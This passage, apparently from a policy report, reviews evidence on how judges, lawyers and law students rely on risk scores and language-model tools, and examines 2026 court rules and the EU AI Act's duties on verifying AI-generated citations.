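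Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that the trial shows what would happen if the PSA came with every case. The trial's only judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat similar cases alike might ignore a score that comes with half the cases but consider one that comes with all of them. The trial may therefore have underestimated the score's influence. They support this with a mathematical model and a simulation, but did not observe any more judges.

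*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes mixed results elsewhere. In a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Polk County, Iowa, judges' decisions shifted towards both more lenient and harsher conditions. Reoffending did not change, and there were signs that more people missed court. In January 2013, officials in Travis County, Texas, began providing risk scores for 75% of defendants. Judges then required money bail less often and detained fewer people before trial, as the county had intended.

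Virginia had less success with a score for sentencing, which it introduced in the early 2000s to keep 25% of non-violent offenders out of prison. Judges received the score in every case but could depart from it. The economists Stevenson and Doleac found that the score influenced sentences. But judges were more lenient than it recommended with young defendants and less lenient with Black defendants, and the overall incarceration rate did not fall. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the score's influence declined over time, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it.

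Small effects can also come from weak studies. A 2019 review combined 22 studies covering more than 1.4 million people and found that risk tools slightly reduced detention and other restrictive placements. When the reviewers left out the 11 studies with serious methodological problems, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Judges can override a score out of skill or prejudice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm they overrode. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address predicted little about how those people would behave. Counting overrides would therefore not show a court which judges were improving on the tool.

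### When the advice is wrong

Some officials seem much more compliant than these judges. In Catalonia, the RisCanvi system rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, and staff disagree with its rating only 3.2% of the time. Yet Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The staff probably don't know this, because the system doesn't display it.

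The 3.2% figure has the same weakness as the agreement rate in Dane County, because nobody knows what the staff would have decided without the rating. The procedure may also discourage disagreement, since accepting a rating is less work than changing it, which requires a second person's approval.

Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments modelled on RisCanvi. In the first, 150 members of the public in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the evidence. Half the participants saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other half gave their own judgement first. The table shows how many judged the third case correctly.

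| Case with wrong advice | Own judgement first | Advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with no advice on screen | 66% | 37% |
| Answer when confirming or changing the advice | 43% | 34% |

Judging first led to much better answers until the wrong advice appeared. Accuracy then fell from 66% to 43%, and the remaining gap between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

Few people adopted the wrong rating outright. When asked to confirm or change it, 25 of the 150 gave the AI's answer and 58 gave the right one. The other 67 chose "medium", a rating the AI never gave. The advice mostly made people unsure about evidence that pointed clearly one way. Counting only the people who accepted the AI's answer would have missed most of this harm.

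The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers and used nine cases with clearer evidence. Again, people who judged a case before seeing the advice gave better initial answers when the advice was wrong. For example, when the evidence pointed to innocence, they put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw the advice first. After responding to the advice, about 30% of each group judged all three cases with wrong advice correctly. Seeing correct advice first had improved people's own judgements in the first experiment, but it made no clear difference in the second.

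Judging before seeing the machine's advice has worked better in other experiments that Agudo and colleagues cite. When Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested, those who made a prediction both before and after seeing a risk score were the most accurate. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people chose which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrate, and those who chose before seeing the AI's answer were better at resisting wrong advice. The final step may explain some of the difference, because Agudo and colleagues' participants had to confirm or change the AI's rating instead of starting from their own answer.

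These participants were members of the public, and judges might resist wrong advice better. But the evidence that judges override risk scores offers little reassurance about language models. A judge can compare a defendant's score of 4 out of 6 with her own impression of the person, but she can't check a tool's description of a case she has never read unless she opens the case. The orders that two federal judges withdrew in 2025 contained incorrect descriptions of cases.

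### A language model for Pakistan's judges

Much better evidence on judges and language models comes from Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, who ran a trial with 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani trial courts. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT with the country's judicial academy. (The paper of the same name by Ferrari and colleagues is a separate work.) JudgeGPT used OpenAI's GPT-4 models, searched about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and linked its footnotes to the passages it had retrieved. The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups:

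- 1,197 judges received the tool and targeted training, which consisted of six 90-minute evening classes with practice in research, drafting and checking sources.
- 180 judges received the tool and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the general course and did not receive the tool.

Judges who had access to the tool but no targeted training used it little. Those with targeted training sent about 212 more prompts each than judges without the tool, while those who took the general course sent only 25 more. Mehmood and colleagues summarise the overall effect of targeted training as a fourfold increase in use. Even judges with targeted training averaged only about five prompts a week, reaching just over 200 each after 40 weeks.

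Targeted training also led judges to use the tool more to improve their own text and summarise documents, and less for open-ended legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce hallucinations. But about a fifth of all prompts asked for something close to the decision itself, such as which way to rule or the reasoning for an order. Surveys might miss these requests, since judges may be reluctant to report them.

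The effect on court output is less certain. Pakistan publishes figures only for whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges who received the tool and targeted training in spring 2024. A district with the median share, about 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases that year, an increase of 6.3% over the average.

This estimate covers only one year after the training. The judges in the two smaller groups did not take their courses until 2025, so the estimate cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the classes. It is also surprisingly large. If the trained fifth of a district's judges produced the whole increase, each of them resolved nearly a third more cases while sending the tool only about five prompts a week, although the average judge in the trial decides 115 cases a month. Perhaps the tool helped with the judgments that took longest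 to write, but some of the increase may have another cause.

The extra cases did not lead to more appeals. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1% of the average rate. This is some evidence that judges did not rush their decisions in ways the parties could see.

Appeal rates cannot reveal errors that nobody noticed. If a judgment misstates a precedent and neither side checks it, the losing side doesn't know it can appeal on that ground. A losing side that does notice may be unable to afford an appeal, and the winner has no reason to complain about an error in its favour.

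Suppose the tool caused trained judges to misstate an authority in 10 of every 1,000 judgments, and the losing side noticed and appealed in one of those ten. In a district where a fifth of the judges had training, the appeal rate would rise by 0.2 per 1,000 cases. The measured fall in the appeal rate was 0.15 per 1,000, so a rise of that size could easily go undetected. Mehmood and colleagues note that it may take several years before researchers can usefully study how often higher courts reverse these decisions.

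They also used a language model to compare opinions the same judges wrote before and after the trial on clarity, facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of pairs from judges with the tool and targeted training, compared with 42% in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. A well-written opinion that misdescribed a case could still score highly on all four criteria unless somebody looked the case up.

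### What AI does for law students

In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), GPT-4 improved law students' answers to multiple-choice exam questions but not to complex essay questions. It helped the weakest students and lowered the results of the best. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Students who used GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis was only slightly and inconsistently better.

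Newer tools did better. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) assigned students to use Vincent AI (a legal research product with retrieval), o1-preview (an OpenAI reasoning model), or no AI. The trial had 127 students, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and they raised productivity in five of the six tasks by a statistically significant 50% to 130%. o1-preview deepened the analysis, while Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations. Both tools date from 2024, so current ones may help more.

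The form of help also matters. Nielsen and colleagues asked 206 law students to find passages in legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and judge the complaints' quality. Each student saw a one-sentence AI summary, AI-highlighted passages, both, or neither. Highlighting cut the time by about 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries made no difference. Students who received both were faster than those without help but slower than those with highlighting alone.

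Highlighting may work better because it directs the reader to the original words, while a summary adds a second text to read and compare. This highlighting marked useful parts of the source, whereas the red shading in the medical experiment marked uncertain words in the AI's answer. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, whose commercial AI model they were testing.

### Using AI early or late

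A trial by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, published in April 2026, tested whether AI weakens students' own legal reasoning. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, describes its four steps. First, about 100 students had up to 75 minutes to combine five supplied sources on an unfamiliar area of property law into a memo setting out the rule. Only one of the two groups could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the students then took a closed-book test and wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem, both without AI. Finally, they had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

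Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that the students who began with AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better and finished them sooner. They did no worse on the closed-book test, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Their second memos, written without AI, were also better. Schwarcz told Law360 that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer" (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*).

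The second memo is weaker evidence for that claim than it seems. Students could consult their first memo while writing it, and the AI group had better first memos, so that group may have reasoned better or just had better notes. The closed-book test is a fairer measure of what students had learned, and it is good evidence that one session with AI did no harm. As the researchers acknowledge, a single session cannot show what years of use would do to a new lawyer's skills.

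In the last step, AI revision tended to improve weak memos but sometimes made strong ones worse. Luck in the grading may explain part of this pattern, since the highest-graded memos would then tend to score lower when regraded, even if unchanged, and the lowest-graded would tend to score higher. Every student revised with AI, so the trial had no unaided revisions for comparison. But the earlier exam experiment also found that AI lowered the best students' results, which makes a real effect more plausible.

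These results do not support a general rule that people should work alone before seeing machine advice. Early help was useful to students who knew nothing about the subject and had a small set of sources. Late help seems riskier when the user already has a good answer. Participants in Agudo and colleagues' study also did worse when they received wrong advice after making a sound judgement themselves.

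### Verification drift

The trials measured speed and quality over a few hours, on tasks set by researchers. Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong, studied how students used AI in ordinary coursework. He writes in LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, that he encouraged students in an elective course to use AI for an assignment on self-driving vehicles and trained them to verify its output. Of the 72 students, 28 agreed to let him study their work.

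Invented sources were rare, but several students cited real sources for claims that were not in them. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine in ten cars from urban areas. In the source, that figure applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another student correctly reported that self-driving trucks had moved more than five billion tons of material, but added a date that was not in the source.

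Alimardani calls the possible cause "verification drift". Users begin cautiously but come to believe that checking is unnecessary because the output sounds confident and gets many details right. This would explain why some lawyers who know about hallucinations still file them. But he did not measure how often students checked at the start and end of their work, so he has not shown that drift occurred. The students may have run out of time or never checked much. The study also had no comparison group, and students who work without AI misreport sources too.

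His account of his own marking is more persuasive. Although he had taught the course and warned the students about plausible errors, he missed several on an ordinary reading and found them only when he spent hours on each assignment comparing every claim with its source.

### When checking costs more than the tool saves

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that checking AI output can cancel out the time a lawyer saves by using AI. Alimardani reaches a similar conclusion for some tasks. Suppose a research memo with 20 authorities takes five hours by hand, and a tool can draft it in ten minutes. If each authority takes 12 minutes to check, the checking takes four hours and the lawyer saves 50 minutes. If each takes 15 minutes, she loses 10 minutes. Checking less always saves time, so a busy lawyer has a reason to do it.

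Schwarcz and colleagues found large productivity gains in trials with students, but some of the gains could have come from students skipping the checks, so the trials do not settle the argument.

The best reply is that checking time depends on how the tool presents its sources. Nielsen and colleagues describe a study by Norkute and others in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of complaints. When the software highlighted the words that had most influenced each summary, the average review time fell 44%, from 148 seconds to 83. Highlighting words that appeared in both the summary and the complaint did not save time. If the first kind of highlighting cut the checking time for the research memo by the same proportion, the lawyer would save more than two and a half hours instead of 50 minutes.

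That reply rests on only two reviewers, and faster checking is an improvement only if it catches the same errors. The highlighting also made the reviewers trust the summaries more, which could lead them to check less carefully. A designer should plant errors in test documents and measure how many reviewers find and how long they take.

Some tasks need less checking. A judge who asks a tool to improve a paragraph she has just written already knows what it should say, so she can quickly see whether the edit changed its meaning. But Yuvaraj's argument remains strong for open-ended research, because even when a tool displays passages, the lawyer still has to search for cases it missed.

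### When to show advice and what to make the user open

Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue that interface design is essential to governing legal AI. The evidence on timing suggests that the design should depend on the task. If the user is learning an unfamiliar area of law, the tool can start with an overview that links to its sources. If a judge has to evaluate evidence or choose a sentence, the tool should ask for her provisional view before showing its own analysis.

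Wrong advice can still pull a judge away from a correct answer, even if the tool asks for her view first. The tool should keep her answer on screen as the default and show only where its analysis differs, with the evidence for each difference. Agudo and colleagues suggest that an AI system should act as a second opinion, and that another person or a committee should examine any disagreement. A court would not have the resources to do that for every ruling, but it might for decisions that put someone in prison.

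The same approach suits revision. A tool that rewrites a whole memo can replace a good argument with a weaker one, and the lawyer may not notice. If the tool made separate suggestions instead, her text would change only where she accepted one.

Disagreeing with the tool should take no more effort than agreeing with it. If a court asks judges for reasons when they depart from a risk score, it should also ask when they follow one, at least in a sample of cases. Asking judges which facts the score left out would help separate those who have better information from those reacting to something irrelevant, such as an out-of-state address.

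The tool should also make the user look at the most important sources. For example, before a lawyer copies a conclusion into a brief, it could require her to open the relevant passage in each authority the conclusion depends on.

However, a compulsory click can become a habit. Nielsen and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the practitioners required to use risk assessment tools complied only formally, often making decisions that did not match the tool's results. A better test might be to ask the lawyer to select the sentence in the opinion that supports her claim. She would have to read the passage to do this, and if no sentence fits, she has found an error. This would take time, so the tool should ask it only for the few authorities that could change the result.

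Training should cover the same habits. The Pakistani judges practised checking sources during their classes. Alimardani recommends practical courses because written guidelines did not prevent errors among his students. But his students had also received practical training, so training probably works best alongside a tool that makes checking easy.

### Why more warnings can catch fewer errors

Raji and Liu explain why adding warnings to a tool can fail. In one of their models, a judge has a limited capacity to respond to "high risk" flags, so she becomes less likely to follow the tool as the share of flagged cases rises. In another, she sees how cases turn out and responds less as the tool's errors accumulate. They cite research on hospital software in which a few false alarms about sepsis were enough to make clinicians less attentive.

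The same could happen with legal citations. Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong. A selective checker flags 12 claims, including 6 of the wrong ones, and the lawyer opens the sources for 90% of them. On average, she finds 5.4 errors by opening about 11 sources. A more sensitive checker flags 45 claims, including 9 of the wrong ones. If she gets tired of false alarms and opens the sources for only half of the flagged claims, she finds an average of 4.5 errors by opening about 22 sources. The more sensitive checker helps her find more errors only if she opens the sources for more than 60% of the claims it flags.

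These percentages are illustrative, and Raji and Liu's models are assumptions about behaviour that researchers still need to test on judges and lawyers. But they show a weakness in any threshold that treats the share of overlooked flags as fixed. If a designer lowers the bar for flagging on the assumption that lawyers overlook one flag in ten, lawyers may start to overlook five in ten.

Warnings can also work by making people think, even when they carry no information about the case. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to make simulated parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The bias figures were random. With the charts, people's decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone, and were marginally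 fairer than with only the recommendations.

The effect may not last once people have seen hundreds of such charts, or if they learn that the figures are random. A vendor should therefore measure how often users open flagged sources in the first week and again after months of use. If the rate falls, removing the least accurate flags would probably help more than making all of them brighter.

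## What court rules and professional duties require

Better tool design can make AI output easier to check, but courts mostly regulate the people who must check it. Their AI rules cover people who file documents and, to a lesser extent, judges and their staff. Very few rules of any kind bind the companies that make the tools.

### Duties older than AI

In civil cases in US federal trial courts, the basic duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Whoever signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports her position, and that evidence supports her factual claims. Rule 11 doesn't mention AI, but a lawyer who files an invented case without looking it up violates the rule whether or not AI produced the case. Relying on a colleague's check is also risky. The U.S. District Court for the District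 of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed one side's filings, which contained fabricated and misrepresented authority, had violated Rule 11.

Lawyers also have duties under professional ethics rules. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers in states that adopt them. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* explains that Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers to make false statements to a court or to offer evidence they know is false.

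The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the Model Rules to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, for example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read every contract herself if she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

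This is one of the few cases where a tool's measured accuracy changes what its user must do. But the opinion doesn't specify how large the smaller set must be, and a lawyer who checks 30 summaries and finds no mistakes still can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%.

### What the 2026 rules add

Several courts have now written the duty to check into their own rules. On 28 May 2026, in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, the Supreme Court of Florida announced a one-line addition to Rule 2.515, which lists what a person represents by signing a court document. Since 15 June, each signer has represented that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". After notice and a chance to be heard, sanctions can range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

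The new line about authorities applies to every filing, whether or not AI was used. Signers vouch that there are "good grounds" for a document only to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, but the new line has no such qualification. Read literally, it makes even an honest mistake a violation, although the court can choose not to impose a sanction.

Connecticut's judges adopted a rule specific to AI on 23 June, with immediate effect. Anyone who uses generative AI to create or edit a filing must "independently verify all citations, legal authorities or evidence produced by generative AI", according to Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The word "evidence" matters because chatbots have invented testimony as well as cases. A plaintiff who fails to check can lose the case through a nonsuit, and a defendant can lose through a default judgment.

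New York took a looser approach with the optional model rule in Part 161. The full text, in Pospis Law's *New York Courts' New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers fabricated statutes and "other material" as well as cases. Anyone who uses an AI tool is also expected to "understand that tool's capabilities and limitations".

On 26 October, the New York courts followed with a guide for lawyers. According to the Taiwanese news report *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」* (何, 2026), the guide advises lawyers to check every fact, quotation and claim against an authoritative database such as Westlaw or Lexis, look for hidden bias, and keep a written record of the checks. Five days later, the state's bar association approved *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (New York State Bar Association, 2026), a 96-page document with separate guidelines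 on competence, reliability and verification.

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five other states, approved a rule on filings that use AI on 20 November. Lawyers and people representing themselves will have to certify that a human has verified the authorities and quotations in these filings (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The court's new local rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to its page *FRAP and Local Rules*.

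*Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (РАПСИ, 2026), a Russian legal news report that relays Reuters, gives the fullest account of a US court's rules on using AI in court documents. Under the rules, a person must check that each authority exists, that quotations and references are accurate, and that the cited decisions support the arguments. The court can penalize the lawyer, the client or both, including by treating the affected argument as waived or dismissing the appeal.

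A committee that advises Pennsylvania's supreme court has proposed an AI verification rule for people who file court documents (Couloumbis, 2026, *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*, 6 November). Oklahoma's highest criminal court already has such a rule, *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which requires a person responsible for the document to verify every portion that AI "produced or modified".

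The table compares these rules with an order by Nina Wang, a federal trial judge in Colorado.

| Rule | In force | What the filer must make sure of | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Wang's order | 1 December 2025 | AI-drafted language is accurate and cited cases are real | Every filing must state whether AI was used |
| New York model rule | 1 June 2026, where a judge adopts it | No fabricated cases, statutes or other material | None |
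| Florida Rule 2.515 | 15 June 2026 | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | None, and local courts may not require it |
| Connecticut section 4-9 | 23 June 2026 | Citations, authorities and evidence from AI are verified | None beyond the signature, which certifies compliance |
| Oklahoma Rule 1.17 | 2026 | Everything AI wrote or changed is accurate | None |
| Tenth Circuit rule | 1 January 2027 | Authorities exist, quotations match, and cases support the arguments | A certificate of human review for AI-assisted filings |

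### Errors the wording may miss

All of these rules cover invented cases, but they differ on real cases that don't support the point they are cited for, which is the problem in 42% of the matters in Charlotin's database. The Tenth Circuit's rule covers this directly. In Florida, "accurately cited" clearly covers a wrong volume number, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover a correct reference to a case that held the opposite. New York's model rule is aimed at fabricated material, which doesn't include a real case that was misread.

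Older duties fill much of this gap. In a March 2026 ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, a federal court described a "fundamental duty" to confirm that authorities support the propositions they are cited for, whether or not anyone used AI. So the narrower wording probably won't excuse a lawyer who misstates a holding. It may still affect what she checks, because a lawyer who must certify that her cases exist will check that first.

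Omissions are harder for these rules to address. Model Rule 3.3 requires a lawyer to tell the court about controlling authority that directly contradicts her position if her opponent hasn't raised it, but only if she knows about it. If her research tool misses such a case, she doesn't know about it, so the rule doesn't require her to disclose it. A search report like the one described earlier would at least show her where the tool had not looked.

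### Disclosing the use of AI

Verifying a citation, certifying the verification, and disclosing AI use are separate duties, and courts disagree most about disclosure. Judge Wang's order, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence ("AI") in Court Filings* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025), requires every filing to include a certificate signed by everyone who helped draft the filing, even if nobody used AI. Appeals from her court go to the Tenth Circuit, so a lawyer may have to meet different requirements in the district court and on appeal in the same case.

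Florida has banned such local requirements. Its supreme court called them reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" they had created across the state. New York's reasoning is that filers have the same duties whether or not they used AI, so they shouldn't have to report it.

Disclosing AI use could help a court decide which briefs to check first. That worked better when few lawyers used AI. Now that Westlaw and Lexis include it, most filings may soon carry the same disclosure, and a judge would learn little from it. Having signers certify specific checks seems more useful, since it at least reminds them what to look for.

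Some lawyers object to certification as well. In late 2023, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the text it generated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule* gives the wording. An article in Texas Lawbook argued that the proposal largely repeated existing rules and could start side disputes about how a brief was written. The court dropped the proposal in 2024, and its notice, *Court Action on Proposed AI Rule*, confirms that it has no such rule.

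The Tenth Circuit's similar proposal drew only a few comments in 2026. The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, accepted that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that nobody had checked properly (InternetUA, *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи*, 2026, relaying Reuters). That is a reasonable answer to the objection that the rule repeats existing duties, if a more specific reminder changes what people do, but nobody has tested whether it does.

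A national rule on AI looks unlikely soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the federal judiciary's efforts have stalled over the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar committee has instead asked for a national framework within the Model Rules.

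### Catching the other side's fakes

Some courts now also expect lawyers to find the fabrications in their opponents' briefs. The ABA Journal traces the trend to a California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in September 2025. The court found the appeal frivolous but refused to award the winning side its legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers had not pointed out the fake citations. Two months later, a Minnesota court told another lawyer that courts "should not be left as the last line of defense" against fictional cases. It did not sanction him because he had not cited any fictional cases himself.

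In a dispute over custody of a dog, the woman's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The man's lawyer replied without noticing they were fake, then drafted a proposed order that cited them, and the trial judge adopted it. The man appealed, arguing that the ruling relied on fake cases. In March 2026, a California appeals court agreed that it did, but held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had put the cases into the order.

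Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, says sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate is a "slippery slope." The dog case doesn't quite raise that problem, because the lawyer had submitted the fake cases herself. *Noland* comes closer, but the court withheld a fee award, which is milder than a fine. April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these decisions, replies that a lawyer who reads the cases cited against her client will discover the fakes anyway.

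Dawson is right about a lawyer with time and a database subscription, but a person without a lawyer may have neither. The expectation also creates demand for tools that check an opponent's brief, which makes false alarms from those tools more serious.

### What judges have to do

Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges. The usual remedy for an error in a judgment is an appeal, so courts regulate judges' use of AI mainly through internal policies and guidance.

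In July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office circulated interim guidance that permits AI but warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. It also recommends that users independently verify everything the AI produces. Rodriguez, other judges and an academic made a similar point in guidelines published the same year in the *Sedona Conference Journal*. They added that, as of February 2025, they knew of no generative tool that had fully solved the hallucination problem.

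In England and Wales, the 2025 guidance makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. The judiciary has since published a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, last updated October 2026). It sets out how judges use AI, what safeguards apply and how the judiciary keeps them under review.

California's *Rule 10.430. Generative artificial intelligence use policies* (2025) requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy telling staff and judges to take reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct hallucinations. The rule is binding, but for judges it covers only work outside their role of deciding cases. A separate advisory standard covers their decisions. The state senate was stricter with private arbitrators, and the version of the bill SB 574 it passed in January 2026 would have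 barred them from delegating decisions to generative AI.

New York's policy of October 2025 applies to judges and other court staff (Ballard, *A Code of Artificial Conduct*) and covers all the court system's functions and devices (New York State Unified Court System, *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use*, 2025). Staff may use only products that the court system has approved. A bill from State Senator Michelle Hinchey, S.10741, would go beyond internal policy and prohibit judges from using fabricated authority in their decisions (Observer Today, *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions*, 2026).

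An approved list controls which tools judges use, and a court could refuse to list a product that doesn't show its sources. But none of these policies specifies when a tool should abstain or how it should report a failed search.

### What European law asks of vendors

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main exception, because it places duties on the companies that make AI systems. Its high-risk category includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case, but excludes administrative tools such as software that removes names from judgments.

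Three articles bear on uncertainty:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, its limitations, and foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (which the Act names), and disregard or override its output.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance. The vendor must declare its accuracy figures and the measures behind them.

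These duties would give a court much more information than most vendors now publish. But the Act doesn't specify which accuracy measure vendors must report. A vendor could declare 90% accuracy on ordinary questions and omit its wrong-commitment rate, unless a regulator treated unanswerable questions as a foreseeable circumstance under Article 13. Article 14 requires a design that helps judges stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no test of whether this helps them catch more errors.

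The high-risk category also has gaps. It depends on a tool's intended purpose, so a research tool sold to a court is high-risk, while the same tool sold to a law firm generally isn't. A general chatbot that a judge consults on her own initiative may also fall outside the category. Another exception covers some narrow or preparatory tasks, and a vendor might argue that summarising a file is one of them.

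The Act as adopted applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category. A court that wants to rely on them before then needs to check which date applies, or write the same requirements into its contract.

In the United States, Colorado is drafting rules under two new laws, one on automated decision-making and one on chatbots. The *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) covers developers' obligations, disclosure and reporting. The rules may not apply to legal research, since a tool that finds cases for a lawyer doesn't obviously make a decision about anyone.

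### Why courts regulate the person

Apart from the European Act, these rules tell people what to check and place no requirements on the tools. For example, the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's order *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025) finds that AI platforms "do not provide the necessary guarantees of accuracy and reliability" for legal writing, but it addresses its instructions to the parties.

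Courts have good reasons to hold lawyers responsible for the filings they sign. Courts have power over the people who appear before them, but usually none over a software company that isn't a party to the case. A signature also settles who is responsible. If a lawyer could blame her research tool, every bad citation might lead to a second dispute about what she typed, what the tool produced and which version was running.

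Rules about people also last longer than rules about tools. Florida's line about authorities would apply to a case invented by a chatbot, a careless clerk or some future product. Connecticut's rule lists examples of generative AI, and two of them were out of date when the judges adopted it. Google had renamed Bard in 2024, and the search engine Neeva had closed in 2023. The words "and similar technology" let the rule cover tools it doesn't name, but a detailed standard for tool design would go out of date faster than a list of names.

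This approach has a weakness, because it depends on checking, which people predictably skip. Participants in the ChatGPT citation experiment checked the sources of about one answer in ten, and lawyers still file fake cases after three years of publicised sanctions. Henderson reports that Charlotin sees fewer hallucination cases this year and credits greater awareness and better models. Yet by 19 October Charlotin's database listed 1,264 matters from 2026, compared with 939 from all earlier years. Both can be true if the monthly count peaked early in the year, but then the fall is recent and may be partly due to better models.

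The penalties can also affect clients who had no part in choosing the tool. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals states in its order adopting the rule that a lawyer's failure to check the tool's output can lead the court to treat an argument as waived. That client may be in prison and may not know that the lawyer used AI.

Meanwhile, the vendor can often prevent an error more cheaply than anyone else, but it bears little of the error's cost. Demir's test gives a rough idea of the incentives. If a wrong citation costs $500 and a review costs $50, as in the earlier illustration, adding a second model to Gemini would save users $45,000 in wrong citations per 1,000 questions and cost them $4,850 in unnecessary reviews. The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary research. The vendor would receive none of it directly, and its customers would see more refusals.

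Competition could correct this if lawyers could compare tools, but they mostly can't because few vendors publish error rates on questions with no right answer. Under New York's model rule, lawyers are expected to understand a tool's limitations, which they can't do if only the vendor knows them.

It would be better to split the duty between the lawyer and the vendor. The lawyer should remain responsible for what she files, since she can read an opinion herself. The vendor should be responsible for what the tool searched, which checks it ran, and how often it is wrong, since only the vendor can see or control these things.

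### What a rule on tools could require

A short rule could put most of the vendor's share into effect:

An AI tool must not present words as a quotation unless software has matched them to the source. It must show the supporting passage beside each statement of law or mark the statement as unconfirmed. If it finds no supporting authority, it must report this and list the courts, collections and dates it searched. If a citator warns about an authority, the tool must show the warning beside every statement that relies on that authority, even if it omits the citation. The vendor must publish the tool's wrong-commitment and false-abstention rates for each task it advertises, and update them whenever it changes the model. The court or firm that buys the tool must be able to set a minimum threshold that no prompt can lower.

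The fourth clause addresses the Westlaw answers that stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The fifth calls for both rates because either can mislead on its own, and it sets no maximum because users need different levels of caution.

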